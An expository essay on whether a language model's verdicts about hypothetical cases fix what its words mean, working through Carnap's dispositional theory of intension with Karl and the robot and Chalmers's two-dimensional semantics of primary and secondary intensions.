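# Whether responses to hypothetical cases fix what a language model's terms mean

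## The question and the ideas it depends on

Some philosophers of language look for a term's meaning in the verdicts a speaker would give about what it applies to, in both real and imagined cases. Rudolf Carnap made the idea testable in the 1950s, and David Chalmers has defended an idealised version since the 1990s. Their opponents look instead to the part a term plays in thinking, to the history of the word and the community that uses it, or to what speakers intend. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are a new kind of speaker, and their verdicts are unusually easy to collect. Do those verdicts fix what a model's terms mean, or are they only evidence of it? And do they explain anything the model does?

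Suppose someone describes to a model a liquid that has the colour, taste and texture of water and quenches thirst, but that chemists find to be a quite different compound from H2O. The case comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, and the standard philosophical answer is that the liquid is not water. Ordinary people are less decided. Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O*, found that people sort natural kinds such as water by two sets of criteria, only one of which concerns underlying make-up.

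So a single verdict, whether from a person or a model, shows little about what "water" means. The verdict may change if the case changes slightly, for example if the liquid fills the seas of a distant planet or turns out to have filled ours all along. If verdicts fix the meaning of "water" at all, they do so through their pattern across all such cases. Stating that idea exactly requires some vocabulary that philosophers developed for other purposes.

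### Extension and intension

The extension of an expression is what it applies to. Chalmers gives the usual assignments in *Two-Dimensional Semantics*. The extension of the name "Don Bradman" is a particular cricketer, the extension of "cat" is the class of cats, and the extension of a sentence is its truth-value, so the extension of "Plato was a philosopher" is *true*.

Two terms can share an extension, applying to exactly the same things, and still differ in meaning. W. V. Quine's examples are "renate", a creature with a kidney, and "cordate", a creature with a heart. Every actual creature with one organ has the other, but it took empirical work to find that out, and nobody would call the words synonyms. The difference appears in hypothetical cases. There might have been animals with hearts and no kidneys, and "cordate" would have applied to them while "renate" would not.

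A term's intension captures this. It is a function that takes each possible world to the term's extension in that world. Write R(w) for the class of renates in world w, C(w) for the class of cordates in w, and @ for the actual world. Then R(@) = C(@), but R(w) ≠ C(w) for at least one other w, so R and C are different functions. Anyone who has the intension and knows which world is actual can get the extension, but the extension is not enough to determine the intension.

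### Frege's puzzle

Gottlob Frege raised a related problem in 1892. "Hesperus" is an old name for the evening star and "Phosphorus" for the morning star, and both are the planet Venus. "Hesperus is Hesperus" is trivial, but "Hesperus is Phosphorus" was an astronomical discovery. If a name contributed only its bearer to the meaning of a sentence, the two sentences would mean the same thing, and it would be hard to see what the astronomers had learned.

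Frege concluded that a name has a sense as well as a bearer. He meant sense to explain why some identity statements are informative and others trivial, so two names share a sense only if nobody could learn anything from being told that they name the same thing. A word's sense, together with how the world is, was also meant to determine the word's extension. And sense was meant to allow for someone who believes that Hesperus is a planet but doubts that Phosphorus is. Frege did not make it very clear what kind of thing a sense is.

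Carnap suggested in 1947 that an intension could fill much of this role. On Chalmers's reconstruction, the hope is that if "a = b" is knowable a priori, that is, by reasoning alone, then a and b coincide in every possible world and the two terms have the same intension, and that if establishing "a = b" takes observation, then a and b differ in some world and the terms have different intensions. "Renate" and "cordate" fit this pattern.

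If Saul Kripke is right, "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" have the same intension. Kripke argued that when people describe how things might have been, a name still refers to the object it actually names. Venus might have had a different orbit, but there is no possible world in which Hesperus is one thing and Phosphorus another. "Water" and "H2O" also share an intension. In both cases it took observation to discover that the two terms refer to the same thing, so intensions of this kind cannot be Frege's senses.

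Much of the later work tries to repair the link by distinguishing two ways of considering an imagined world, either as a way our own world might turn out to be or as a way things might have gone, given what our world is actually like. If we ask a model the water question without specifying which we mean, its verdict will be hard to interpret.

### Profiles

A *counterfactual behavioural profile*, or profile for short, is the pattern of verdicts a speaker or model would give on whether a term applies, across every case anyone could put to them. It looks much like an intension, since both pair cases with verdicts and both cover far more cases than ever come up.

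An intension and a profile are still different things. An intension maps worlds to extensions, and it contains no mistakes because it gives what the term in fact applies to. A profile maps descriptions to responses, including mistaken ones. If someone would call a whale a fish, that response is in their profile for "fish", along with every slip of attention, every misreading of a long question and every case in which different wording would have changed the answer. Getting from a profile to an intension requires a rule about which responses to count, and much of the disagreement between Carnap and Chalmers is about that rule. Experimenters also never have the whole profile, since they can only sample it at a few dozen or a few thousand points and extrapolate from those.

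### What a language model is, for this purpose

With a human speaker it is natural to doubt whether there is a fact about what they would have said to a question nobody asked. With a language model the doubt has less of a hold. Such a model is an artificial neural network: a very large array of numbers, the weights, which stay fixed once training is over. Given a text, the network computes a probability for every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. The software picks a token in line with those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. As Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, explains, the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

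P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = ∏ P(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

So the weights already settle how probable each complete answer to each prompt is, whether or not anyone ever types the prompt.

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, treats a model as exactly this, a family of probability distributions over outputs, one for each prompt. Suppose the model received prompt x and produced y. What might it have produced if the prompt had been x\*? Beckers's answer is that one need only run x\*:

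P\*(Y\* = y\* | Y = y, X = x, X\* = x\*) = P(Y = y\* | X = x\*)

The left side is the probability of output y\* in the imagined case, given what actually happened, and the right side is the ordinary probability of y\* when someone really enters x\*. Other researchers prefer a more complicated method that biases the imagined output towards the actual one, which may suit some questions about a single past occasion. But a profile describes a model's standing disposition, and the plain distribution is enough for that. Each entry in the profile is therefore a probability distribution (for example, 80 per cent "no" and 20 per cent "yes"), and turning it into a verdict takes a further step.

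The distribution depends on settings such as the *temperature*, which controls how far chance enters into the choice of token, and Beckers accepts that a model under different settings is in effect a different model. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the model should behave as a simple function from prompts to answers. In practice, the same prompt can still get different answers from a commercial service. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, the main cause is that servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The order matters because computers round as they go. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. This is a practical problem for experimenters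 more than a difficulty of principle, because the response is definite again if the batch is also held fixed.

It also matters which system the profile belongs to. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, points out that people use "large language model" both for the bare network and for the assistant that a company builds around it. As Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, training on an enormous body of text yields a base model, which continues any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then turn it into an assistant by training it further on sample conversations and on human rankings of its replies. The base model and the assistant will often respond differently to the water question. Schüle thinks that the later training leaves a model's core semantic abilities largely unchanged, but acknowledges that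 others disagree.

The account above describes a model's responses but leaves open whether its words have meaning. Millière and Buckner call the inference from "its developers trained it to predict tokens" to "all it does is predict tokens" the "redescription fallacy".

### Three claims about profiles

Someone who says that a model's answers show it means the same thing by "water" as we do might be making any of three claims, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

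According to the **evidence** claim, a profile is a guide to meaning. Hardly anyone denies this for people, since asking about cases is an ordinary way to find out what somebody means by a word. How good a guide it is depends on the speaker. Millière and Buckner stress that a system's performance on a task is at best defeasible evidence of the underlying competence, since a model can succeed because similar items appeared in its training text and can fail for reasons unrelated to that competence. For example, Putnam's thought experiment about water is famous, and a model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly met the standard verdict many times. A "no" may reflect the philosophical literature and reveal very little about how the model handles "water" elsewhere.

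The **constitution** claim, which is much stronger, is that the profile makes the meaning what it is. If so, two speakers with the same profile cannot differ in meaning, and a person who somehow had the whole profile would have nothing left to discover about the meaning. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), Chalmers imagines two physically identical text-only thinkers, one on Earth and one on a planet with a different watery liquid, and holds that their word "water" refers to different substances. Because they are physically identical, they would respond alike to every prompt. If Chalmers is right about them, the profile does not fix what the word refers to, though it could still fix some other part of the meaning. The evidence claim is unaffected, since a profile can be a good guide to something that it does not by itself determine.

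Another claim, **explanation**, is that a profile accounts for what a speaker or model does. If having the concept of water just *is* having a certain pattern of responses, then a model's answer of "no" is part of that pattern, and saying that the model answered "no" because of its concept comes close to citing the answer as its own cause. Constitution therefore does not imply explanation, and may even make it harder to establish. Explanation does not require constitution either, since an engineer could use a profile to account for a model's mistakes without taking a view on whether its words mean anything.

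### Semantics and metasemantics

The constitution claim is *metasemantic*. A *semantic* statement, such as "the extension of 'cat' is the class of cats", gives what a term means or applies to. Metasemantics is the study of what makes such statements true. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) discuss Putnam's case and ask what makes "water" refer to H2O when we use it and to something else when people on the other planet use it. They answer that different stuff figured in the history of the word in the two places. Another philosopher could reject that answer and still accept everything they say about what the word refers to.

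Identifying a word's intension does not answer the metasemantic question either. If we say that "cordate" has a certain function as its intension, we describe its meaning precisely, but we have not explained why the word has that function and not another.

The two inquiries also produce different questions about imagined worlds. Robert Stalnaker, whose work Chalmers surveys, considers what an utterance would have expressed if people had used its words differently, for instance if "Hesperus" had been a name for Mark Twain. Stalnaker calls this use of possible worlds metasemantic because it concerns how words get their meanings. For a profile, by contrast, someone who asks whether "water" applies to an imagined liquid wants the respondent to use the word as they use it now, whatever the inhabitants of the imagined world call the liquid.

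Millière and Buckner observe that throughout the debate about meaning in language models, what counts as evidence depends on one's metasemantic commitments, or views about what fixes meaning. Someone who thinks history fixes reference will want to know where the training text came from, while someone who holds the constitution claim will want more of the model's responses to hypothetical cases.

### The main answers

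Carnap held that a term's intension for a speaker is the speaker's disposition to apply the term to possible cases. He imagined putting questions about such cases to a robot, and Allen, in *Carnap's Robot Redux*, has used a language model as that robot. For Chalmers, meaning depends on what the speaker would judge, on ideal reflection, about each way the world might turn out to be. Others hold that a term's meaning lies in its connections with other terms in inference and thought, and Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that models can learn these connections from text. Externalists hold that meaning depends partly on a speaker's surroundings, history or community, so a model's words could refer to things through the human usage they derive from. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* defends the view that words need the right kind of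 intentions behind them and that models cannot plausibly have such intentions. Kripke drew from Wittgenstein the sceptical view that no finite record of use settles which meaning a speaker has in mind, and *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning as Use* (2026) applies it to language models.

People can combine these answers, and may give one for the bare network and another for the assistant. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts positions by whether bare models have meaning, whether chatbots trained on feedback do, whether meaning is a matter of inference or of reference, and whether reference has internal or external causes. These four two-way choices give sixteen possible positions, and Søgaard finds that only five have had defenders.

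## Meaning as the disposition to apply a term: Carnap

Carnap's account of meaning is a reply to Quine, who accepted that a linguist could find out a word's extension but doubted that there was anything further to find out. A lexicographer compiling the first dictionary of an unfamiliar language watches what people apply a word to and then writes an English phrase beside it, although many other English phrases would fit the same observations. Quine thought the lexicographer was in a worse position than someone guessing the size of Hercules from his foot. That guess may be wrong, but Hercules has a size. Until somebody defines synonymy, Quine wrote, there is "nothing for the lexicographer to be right or wrong about".

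Carnap (1955), in *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, quotes this complaint and names the two sides. The *extensionalist* thesis is that the choice between entries that fit the same extension is a matter of convenience, guided perhaps by simplicity. The *intensionalist* thesis, which Carnap defends, is that each entry is an empirical hypothesis about the speakers, which their linguistic behaviour can support or undermine.

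Carnap had already defined intensions for artificial languages in 1947. The rules of such a language settle the intension of every expression, and the facts then settle its extension (*Semantics*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Carnap). The rules give the meaning of "human", for example, but we have to investigate to learn whether Walter Scott is human. Nobody laid down such rules for German. Quine suspected that Carnap's definitions, even if correct as logic, were arbitrary unless intensions also showed up in the behaviour of real speakers. Carnap did not accept that a technical concept needs an everyday counterpart, but he thought the simplest way to answer Quine would be to describe a test for the everyday concept.

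### Karl and the unicorn

Carnap imagines a linguist who knows no German and studies the speech of one man, Karl, at one time. The linguist begins with extensions, which were not in dispute. He points at things, asks Karl about them, and sorts them into those Karl will call "Hund" (dog), those he refuses to call "Hund", and those on which he won't commit himself. The third group shows how vague the word is. The linguist may misunderstand Karl, Karl may be wrong about the animal in front of him, and any generalisation to untested animals may fail. But every empirical science faces such risks, and Carnap doesn't treat them as an objection to intensions, since nobody treats them as an objection to extensions.

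Now suppose that two linguists agree about what Karl would say of every object in the region, or even in the whole world. They can still write different entries for the same word:

- *Pferd*: horse
- *Pferd*: horse or unicorn

Since there are no unicorns, the two entries have the same extension, and nothing Karl says about an actual animal can support one over the other. Carnap proposes asking about animals that don't exist. The linguist can describe a unicorn in German without naming it, point to a real horse and ask Karl to imagine it with a horn in the middle of its forehead, or show him a picture. He then asks whether Karl would call such a thing "Pferd".

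| What the linguist puts to Karl | Answer if "Pferd" means *horse* | Answer if "Pferd" means *horse or unicorn* |
|---|---|---|
| An actual horse | Yes | Yes |
| An actual cow | No | No |
| A described or pictured unicorn | No | Yes |

The entries make different predictions about what Karl will do, so there is something for the lexicographer to be wrong about.

Carnap's other example depends entirely on imagined cases. German dictionaries translate "Einhorn" as "unicorn" and "Kobold" as "goblin". Suppose an editor swaps the two translations. Neither unicorns nor goblins exist, so all four words have the same empty extension, and an extensionalist has to say that only the habits of lexicographers favour the usual entries. Carnap asks whether someone who had learned both languages through use, without lessons or dictionaries, would accept the swapped translations, and obviously they would not.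 Since no actual thing is an Einhorn or a Kobold, whatever that person knows about the difference between the two words must concern things that do not exist.

The linguist may use any case that he can describe without contradiction, even one that the laws of nature exclude. If Karl believes that every P is Q by a law of nature, the linguist must still ask him whether he would apply the word to a P that is not Q. Otherwise the linguist would mistake Karl's opinions about the world for part of what his word means. Roderick Chisholm soon objected that Carnap's test cannot distinguish such opinions from meaning.

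Carnap expected the extensionalist to reply that ordinary people won't answer questions about things that don't exist. If Karl were that stubborn, Carnap said, the linguist could lie and claim to have seen a unicorn. But he thought this unnecessary, because people readily talk about dreams, fairy tales, and plans they may never carry out. He also pointed to a 1953 book by the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess, who had tested claims of synonymy with questionnaires. In some of the questions, Naess asked whether people could imagine circumstances in which they would accept one sentence and reject another.

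### Vagueness that actual cases hide

Questions about imagined cases also reveal a kind of vagueness that the linguist would otherwise miss, which Carnap calls *intensional vagueness*. His example is "Mensch" (human being). Practically no animals now living on earth are borderline cases. Karl may hesitate over some of our distant ancestors, but they form a fairly small group. If the linguist describes creatures halfway between a man and a dog, or a man and a hawk, Karl will often have no answer, because he has never had a reason to think about them (unless he is a student of mythology or a science-fiction fan).

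Carnap concludes that Karl "does not completely understand his own word". This is odd if the word's meaning for Karl is just how he is disposed to use it, because where he has no disposition either way, there is no further fact about the meaning for him to have missed. It would fit Carnap's view better to say that the word's meaning for Karl is incomplete.

Scientists often complete such meanings by decision. Carnap observes that the oldest chemistry books listed many properties of water without marking any as essential, so a reader cannot tell which properties the author would have given up. Later chemists defined water by the formula H2O, and then by the diagram of the molecule's structure. They defined the elements first by atomic weight, then by position in Mendeleev's table, and then by the number of protons. On this picture, later chemists settled whether the watery liquid that is not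 H2O counts as water, which the old books had left open. Putnam and Kripke read this history differently, since they think "water" referred to H2O all along.

### The definition

Carnap's definition makes the intension of a predicate Q, for a speaker X, the general condition that an object y must meet for X to be willing to apply Q to y. He regards X's command of a language as a system of connected dispositions to respond. For Q to have the property F as its intension is for one of those dispositions to be this:

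X is disposed to apply Q to y if and only if y has F.

The definition is relative to a speaker and, strictly, to a time. It covers what "Pferd" means for Karl this year, not what it means in German generally.

A single condition F leaves no room for hesitation, so Carnap replaces it with a pair:

- X says yes to "Is y a Q?" if and only if y has F₁.
- X says no if and only if y has F₂.
- If y has neither, X says neither, and the property of having neither is the *zone of vagueness*.

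Suppose twelve colour cards run by small steps from a clear green (card 1) to a clear blue (card 12). Karl calls cards 8 to 12 "blau", denies that cards 1 to 5 are "blau", and won't commit on 6 and 7. So F₁ is being at least as blue as card 8, F₂ is being at least as green as card 5, and the shades in between make up the zone. Now suppose that everything in Karl's town is greener than card 4 or bluer than card 9. Karl never hesitates over anything he actually meets, so "blau" has a sharp extension in the town even though its intension for him is vague.

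Karl's neighbour Anna says yes to the same cards as Karl but gives a firm no to cards 6 and 7. They agree about every object in town and about everything that is definitely blue, but their F₂ conditions differ, so the word does not have quite the same intension for both.

Carnap needs only the evidence claim for the interviews about unicorns, but his definition also commits him to the constitution claim. Someone could accept his method for choosing between dictionary entries and still reject the definition, perhaps because people are also disposed to make mistakes.

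Carnap does not identify the intension with a function from worlds to extensions in this paper. In a note he mentions C. I. Lewis, who had defined something close to an intension as a classification of all the thinkable things a term would apply to. Carnap prefers not to speak of merely possible objects, and treats a possible case as a *kind* of object that might have had members. Chalmers (2011), in *Revisability and Conceptual Change in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism"*, notes the omission and adds the function, because Carnap had suggested it elsewhere and it does not interfere with the procedure.

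Carnap uses intensions to define the other notions that Quine distrusted. Two expressions are *synonymous* for X at a time if they have the same intension for X at that time. A sentence is *analytic* for X, or true by its meaning alone, if its intension covers every possible case. Quine had complained that philosophers explain synonymy through analyticity, analyticity through definition, and so on in a circle. Carnap avoids this circle by starting from what a speaker is disposed to say.

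The definition also gives a test for change of meaning, as Chalmers points out, although Carnap did not use it that way. Quine's best-known argument against analyticity was that people can hold on to any statement, whatever happens, by adjusting enough of their other beliefs, and that they can also give up any statement. Chalmers imagines a man, Fred, who says that all bachelors are untidy. When Fred meets a tidy unmarried man of twenty-five, he says that the man is no bachelor, because bachelors must be over thirty. On Carnap's account, whether Fred has changed what he means by "bachelor" depends on what he would have said if someone had described the tidy young man to him beforehand. If he would have denied that the man was a bachelor, he had an unusual concept of a bachelor all along, but if he would have called him one, the meaning has shifted. So people may be able to hold on to any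 sentence, but sometimes only by changing what it means.

Carnap limits his account to cases where F is an observable property or can be explicitly defined in terms of observable properties, and he works mainly with simple words for visible things, such as "blau" and "Hund". He says that the account extends similarly to sentences and other expressions, but he does not work out the extension. "Water" in the chemist's sense is a harder case than "Pferd", because nobody can tell that a liquid is H2O by looking at it, and defining "H2O" in observable terms would take a lot of work.

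The account also covers only what Carnap calls *designative* or cognitive meaning, roughly the part that bears on whether a sentence is true. "Steed" and "horse" might have the same intension for a speaker and still differ in tone. Carnap grants that emphasis and emotional association can matter a great deal to a listener, but his account leaves them out.

### The robot

We can investigate a disposition in two ways, which Carnap illustrates with a car. To find out whether the car can reach a certain acceleration on a level road from 10 miles an hour, we can drive it and see, or we can study the engine and calculate the answer from the laws of physics. Carnap calls the first method *behaviouristic* and the second *structure analysis*. Only the first is practical with Karl, because nobody could in 1955, or can now, work out what a man would say by examining his nervous system. Carnap therefore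 replaces Karl with a robot whose blueprint we have.

The robot has three input organs. Organ A is a kind of eye, and the investigator places objects in front of it. Organ B takes descriptions of kinds of object, written or punched into a card. Organ C takes the predicate under investigation. The robot uses only one of A and B at a time, so the question is whether the predicate at C applies to the object at A, or to any object that fits the description at B. The robot can affirm, deny or abstain.

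The investigator has to begin with A, because he can't use a description until he knows what its words mean to the robot, and at the start he knows none of them. He presents objects and works out, at least provisionally, the intensions of a small vocabulary, perhaps some words for colours and shapes. He can then use those words to write descriptions for B and find the intensions of further words. A description must not contain the word he is testing, since he would learn nothing about what the robot means by "unicorn" if he put "unicorn" on the card.

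At B, the robot affirms a predicate P when the description logically implies a condition G₁, denies it when the description implies another condition G₂, and otherwise abstains. Suppose the robot uses "blau" as Karl does and the card describes something coloured "somewhere between card 7 and card 9". The description implies neither that the thing is definitely blue nor that it is definitely not, so the robot abstains. Yet an object the colour of card 9 fits the description, and if the investigator places one in front of organ A, the robot says yes. So an abstention at B may show that the predicate is vague, or only that the description gave too little detail. An experimenter who receives "it depends" in answer to a written question has to work out which explanation applies.

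Chalmers objects that descriptions can test a word's meaning only if the words in the descriptions already have settled meanings, and he doubts that Carnap is entitled to assume they do. Carnap can reply that the first words get their interpretation from objects rather than from other words, but this helps only if the robot's responses to objects are enough to fix what those first words mean. Quine later argued that no set of dispositions is enough to fix meaning, and Chalmers reads that argument as partly a response to Carnap's paper.

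Carnap had a further reason for choosing a robot. Some linguists wanted to drop the concept of meaning because the usual explanations of it relied on ideas in the speaker's mind. Carnap argued that if a robot can have intensions, the concept doesn't depend on such ideas. On this view, a machine that can observe and use language has intensions in exactly the sense that Karl does, and there is no further question whether it *really* means anything by its words.

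### Structure analysis and the liquid iron

An investigator with the blueprint can find the intensions without questioning the robot, by calculating which response each input would produce. Carnap thought this method more powerful than testing because it can supply a general result. Testing yields one answer at a time, and the investigator has to guess the rule behind the answers. From the blueprint he may be able to derive that the robot will say yes to "blau" if and only if the object has F₁. He can also calculate how the robot would respond to a unicorn, whether or not unicorns exist.

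Cases that break the laws of physics are harder, because the investigator uses those laws in his calculation. Carnap's example is a body of liquid iron at 60 °F (about 16 °C). Iron at that temperature is solid, and the investigator relies on this fact, since otherwise he could not be sure that the robot's own iron cogwheels would hold together. Suppose that he tries to calculate what the robot would say if someone placed liquid iron at 60 °F in front of organ A. His premises then include both of these:

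1. Any iron body at 60 °F is solid.
2. There is a liquid iron body at 60 °F in front of organ A.

They contradict each other, and every statement follows from a contradiction. We can therefore derive both that the robot says yes and that it says no, so the method cannot determine its answer.

The calculation works with organ B. The second premise is now only that someone has inserted a card with the words "liquid iron body with the temperature of 60 °F" in the robot's language. Such a card could easily exist, so this premise doesn't contradict anything the investigator believes. The robot takes the card's description of y as a premise and draws logical conclusions from it. It doesn't reach a contradiction either, because the law about iron is not among its premises. If the calculation shows that the robot would conclude "y is R", then liquid iron at 60 °F falls within the intension of R for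 the robot, even though iron could never be liquid at that temperature.

This solution depends on Carnap's having designed the robot to reason only from the card. If the robot also consulted its stored knowledge of physics, it would run into the contradiction that the investigator avoided, and we couldn't predict its answer. Carnap can keep the robot's knowledge of iron separate from its understanding of R because he is inventing the robot. We can't separate the two in Karl, or in a language model that learned its physics and its vocabulary from the same texts.

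Language models are otherwise close to what Carnap had in mind, since the weights are a complete blueprint of the network. Allen uses a language model as the robot, but studies it with the behaviouristic method and gives it a definition of the concept, which Carnap's robot never receives. Having the weights doesn't by itself make structure analysis possible, because calculating an answer from them just means running the model on the prompt, which yields one answer to one question. To get the general result Carnap wanted, we would need to derive from the weights that the model outputs "yes" exactly when some condition F₁ holds, which requires knowing how the weights relate to conditions like F₁.

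A model that takes only text also has no organ A. An investigator has to begin by questioning it with descriptions, and so has to assume that the words in them mean to the model what they mean to us. A model that accepts images has something like organ A, so the investigator could at least begin where Carnap says he should.

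## Meaning as rational judgement about scenarios: Chalmers

Carnap's definition counts every settled response. If Karl reliably gets confused by long descriptions and says yes where a clearer thinker would say no, that yes is part of the intension of his word. Like Carnap, David Chalmers holds that speakers show what they mean by how they apply a word to possible cases, that they need no definition to do so, and that different speakers may mean different things by the same word. But Chalmers replaces what the speaker would say with what the speaker could work out by flawless reasoning. He is also more exact than Carnap about what the cases are and how to describe them.

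Chalmers (2004) presents his account as a response to Kripke. He accepts that "water" and "H2O" share the intension that Kripke discussed, but holds that every word also has another intension, closely tied to what a speaker can know by reasoning. He first called Kripke's the *secondary* intension and the other the *primary* intension, and later renamed them *subjunctive* and *epistemic*.

### One world, two verdicts

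On Putnam's Twin Earth, the clear, drinkable liquid in the seas and lakes is a compound called XYZ. We know only from chemistry that our own seas contain H2O. Reasoning without observation can't rule out that our world is like Twin Earth, so we can treat Twin Earth as a way our own world might turn out to be, which Chalmers calls a *scenario*. Suppose chemists announce tomorrow that they have made a systematic mistake and that the liquid in our seas and taps has always been XYZ. We would conclude that water is XYZ, and hardly anyone would say that there had never been any water. So the primary intension of "water" has the value XYZ at this scenario.

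We can also consider the same world as a way things might have gone but didn't. Our seas contain H2O, and we ask what would have been the case if they had contained XYZ instead. XYZ would have looked and tasted like water, but if Kripke and Putnam are right, water would still have been H2O. So the secondary intension has the value H2O. In *The Components of Content*, Chalmers says it isn't obvious that Kripke and Putnam are right about this, but he accepts their view for the sake of discussion.

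The table adds a scenario in which the bright object in the evening sky is Jupiter and the one in the morning sky is Neptune. Each scenario is otherwise like our world. Each cell gives the primary value, then the secondary value.

| Term | The actual world | Twin Earth, with XYZ in the seas | Jupiter in the evening, Neptune in the morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "water" | H2O / H2O | XYZ / H2O | H2O / H2O |
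| "H2O" | H2O / H2O | H2O / H2O | H2O / H2O |
| "Hesperus" | Venus / Venus | Venus / Venus | Jupiter / Venus |
| "Phosphorus" | Venus / Venus | Venus / Venus | Neptune / Venus |

"Water" and "H2O" always have the same secondary values, as do "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", but the primary values differ at Twin Earth for the first pair and at the Jupiter scenario for the second. A term's two intensions always agree in the actual world, because both give what the term applies to there.

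It is possible to combine the two in a single function. Brigandt (2013), in *A Critique of David Chalmers’ and Frank Jackson’s Account of Concepts*, writes I(V, W) for what a term applies to in world W, considered as a way things might have been, on the assumption that scenario V is actual. With @ for the actual world:

- the primary intension at V is I(V, V)
- the secondary intension at W is I(@, W)

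Let T be Twin Earth. For "water", I(@, @) and I(@, T) are both H2O, while I(T, T) and I(T, @) are both XYZ. The value of I(T, @) means that if water has turned out to be XYZ, then it would still have been XYZ even if our seas had been full of H2O. So the secondary intension of "water" depends on what is actually in the seas, and knowing it requires some chemistry. The primary intension doesn't depend on that, because each scenario already specifies the chemistry.

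Some terms behave the same way in both dimensions. Chalmers compares one such term, "the inventor of the zip", with "Julius", a name for whoever in fact invented the zip. If it turns out that Ned Kelly invented the zip, then he is both the inventor of the zip and Julius. But if Ned Kelly *had* invented it, he would have been the inventor of the zip without being Julius. The two expressions have the same primary intension and different secondary intensions.

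The primary intension is a candidate for the part of meaning that physical duplicates share. Chalmers imagines Oscar on Earth and his duplicate on Twin Earth, each of whom says "there is water in my pool". In one scenario, the seas contain XYZ and the pool contains a freak quantity of H2O. If either man accepts that this scenario is his own world, he should reject the sentence. Chalmers argues that the two should also agree about every other scenario. Their word "water" then has the same primary intension, although it refers to H2O for Oscar and XYZ for his twin and has different secondary intensions.

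### How to word the question

Anyone who tests a speaker or a model on such cases gets one intension or the other depending on the grammar of the question.

- "Suppose it turns out that the liquid in our seas is XYZ and always has been. Is water XYZ?" This asks for the primary intension, and the expected answer is yes.
- "If the liquid in our seas had been XYZ instead of H2O, would water have been XYZ?" This asks for the secondary intension, and the standard answer is no.

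"Imagine a world where the seas are full of XYZ. Is that water?" can be read in either the primary or the secondary way. Philosophers usually read "a world in which water is XYZ" in the secondary way, but Chalmers regards that as an arbitrary habit. Two respondents who give opposite answers to the question about the seas may mean the same thing by "water" but have read the question differently.

Another version of the story puts XYZ on a distant planet while our own seas contain H2O. Here respondents should deny that XYZ is water, even when the question uses the "turns out" wording. We would have discovered a liquid that resembles water, and "water" would still apply to the liquid around us. A "no" therefore doesn't show which intension the respondent was using. A case that separates the two intensions has to put XYZ in our own seas.

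A wrong answer to the "had been" question may also come from ignorance. Someone who has never heard that water is H2O can have the usual primary intension and still be unable to say what water would have been on Twin Earth.

### The definition

The "turns out" question is a rule of thumb. For the official definition, Chalmers takes a sentence S, a scenario W and a *canonical description* D of W, and asks what a speaker could know by reasoning alone:

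- S is true at W if "D ⊃ S" is a priori.
- S is false at W if "D ⊃ ¬S" is a priori.
- S is indeterminate at W if neither is a priori.

"⊃" is the material conditional, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So S is true at W when pure reasoning could rule out the combination of D and not-S. Carnap's robot relied on what followed logically from its card, but Chalmers counts whatever a speaker could work out from D using their grasp of S, which may be much more.

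D must contain enough information to settle whether S is true without giving the answer away. If D included the sentence "water is XYZ", anyone could read off that water is XYZ, and we would learn nothing about what "water" means. Carnap kept the word "unicorn" off the card for the same reason. Chalmers is stricter and allows only *neutral* terms, roughly those for which nobody could construct a Twin Earth story. That excludes most names, words for natural kinds such as "water" and "gold", and any word that a speaker uses in whatever sense the community gives it. D uses neutral terms to describe the scenario's physical facts and what goes on in the minds of the people in it.

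D also needs "I" and "now". Suppose a universe contains one planet with H2O in its seas and another with XYZ. Oscar could have a complete impersonal description of that universe and still not know what water is, because he wouldn't know which planet he was on. Someone could also know every objective fact and still not know what time it was. Chalmers therefore models a scenario as a *centred world*, a possible world with one individual and one time marked. When we consider a scenario as actual, we suppose that we are the marked individual and that the marked time is now.

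Nobody could write D down, because Chalmers assumes an idealised language that can describe every scenario completely in neutral terms, and ordinary English can't. Some philosophers argue that even "the clear, drinkable liquid in the seas" isn't neutral, because on another planet the stuff people call "liquid" might be masses of sand that look and behave the same. Chalmers answers that such phrases only roughly describe an intension, which is a function whose values don't depend on our ability to summarise them. That seems right as a defence of the theory, but a tester has only such phrases to work with. Every question put to a person or a model contains at most a small fragment of D, mixed with terms that aren't neutral, and the respondent has to guess the rest.

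### Scrutability and ideal reflection

The definition is of little use unless D usually settles what a term applies to. Chalmers holds that it does. According to his principle of *scrutability*, once we know enough about how the world is, we are in a position to know what our words apply to. His evidence is that we do this all the time. Once people have the records of every match, they can conclude that the greatest cricket player is Don Bradman, whose batting average was 99.94 when the next highest was around 61. If it turned out that Bradman had never played, and that Phil Tufnell had scored more runs and taken more wickets than anyone else, they would conclude that the greatest player was Tufnell. "Great" is vague, and some scenarios may have no single greatest player, but a speaker with enough information should be able to work that out too.

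"In a position to know" is a much weaker condition than knowing. A person may add 47 and 59 and get 116, or say that the nearest star is Alpha Centauri because they forgot the sun. Better reasoning would correct both mistakes, so neither affects what the person's words mean. Only the judgement that ideal reflection would produce counts, even if the person would stick to a different answer after an hour's thought. Chalmers applies this even to mathematics that is too hard for us. If a mathematical claim can be known a priori at all, it is true at every scenario, including for speakers who could never prove it.

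So a primary intension is distinct from a record of what a speaker says or would say. If a speaker would answer "116" when asked for 47 + 59, that answer is part of their profile, but the value of "47 + 59" is 106 at every scenario. To exclude such errors, we must know what follows from a description given what the speaker means, and the speaker's meaning is what we wanted to find out. The problem is easy to miss in arithmetic because we already know the right answers. If a model gives an odd verdict about "knowledge" or "water", we may be unable to tell whether it has reasoned badly or has an unusual concept.

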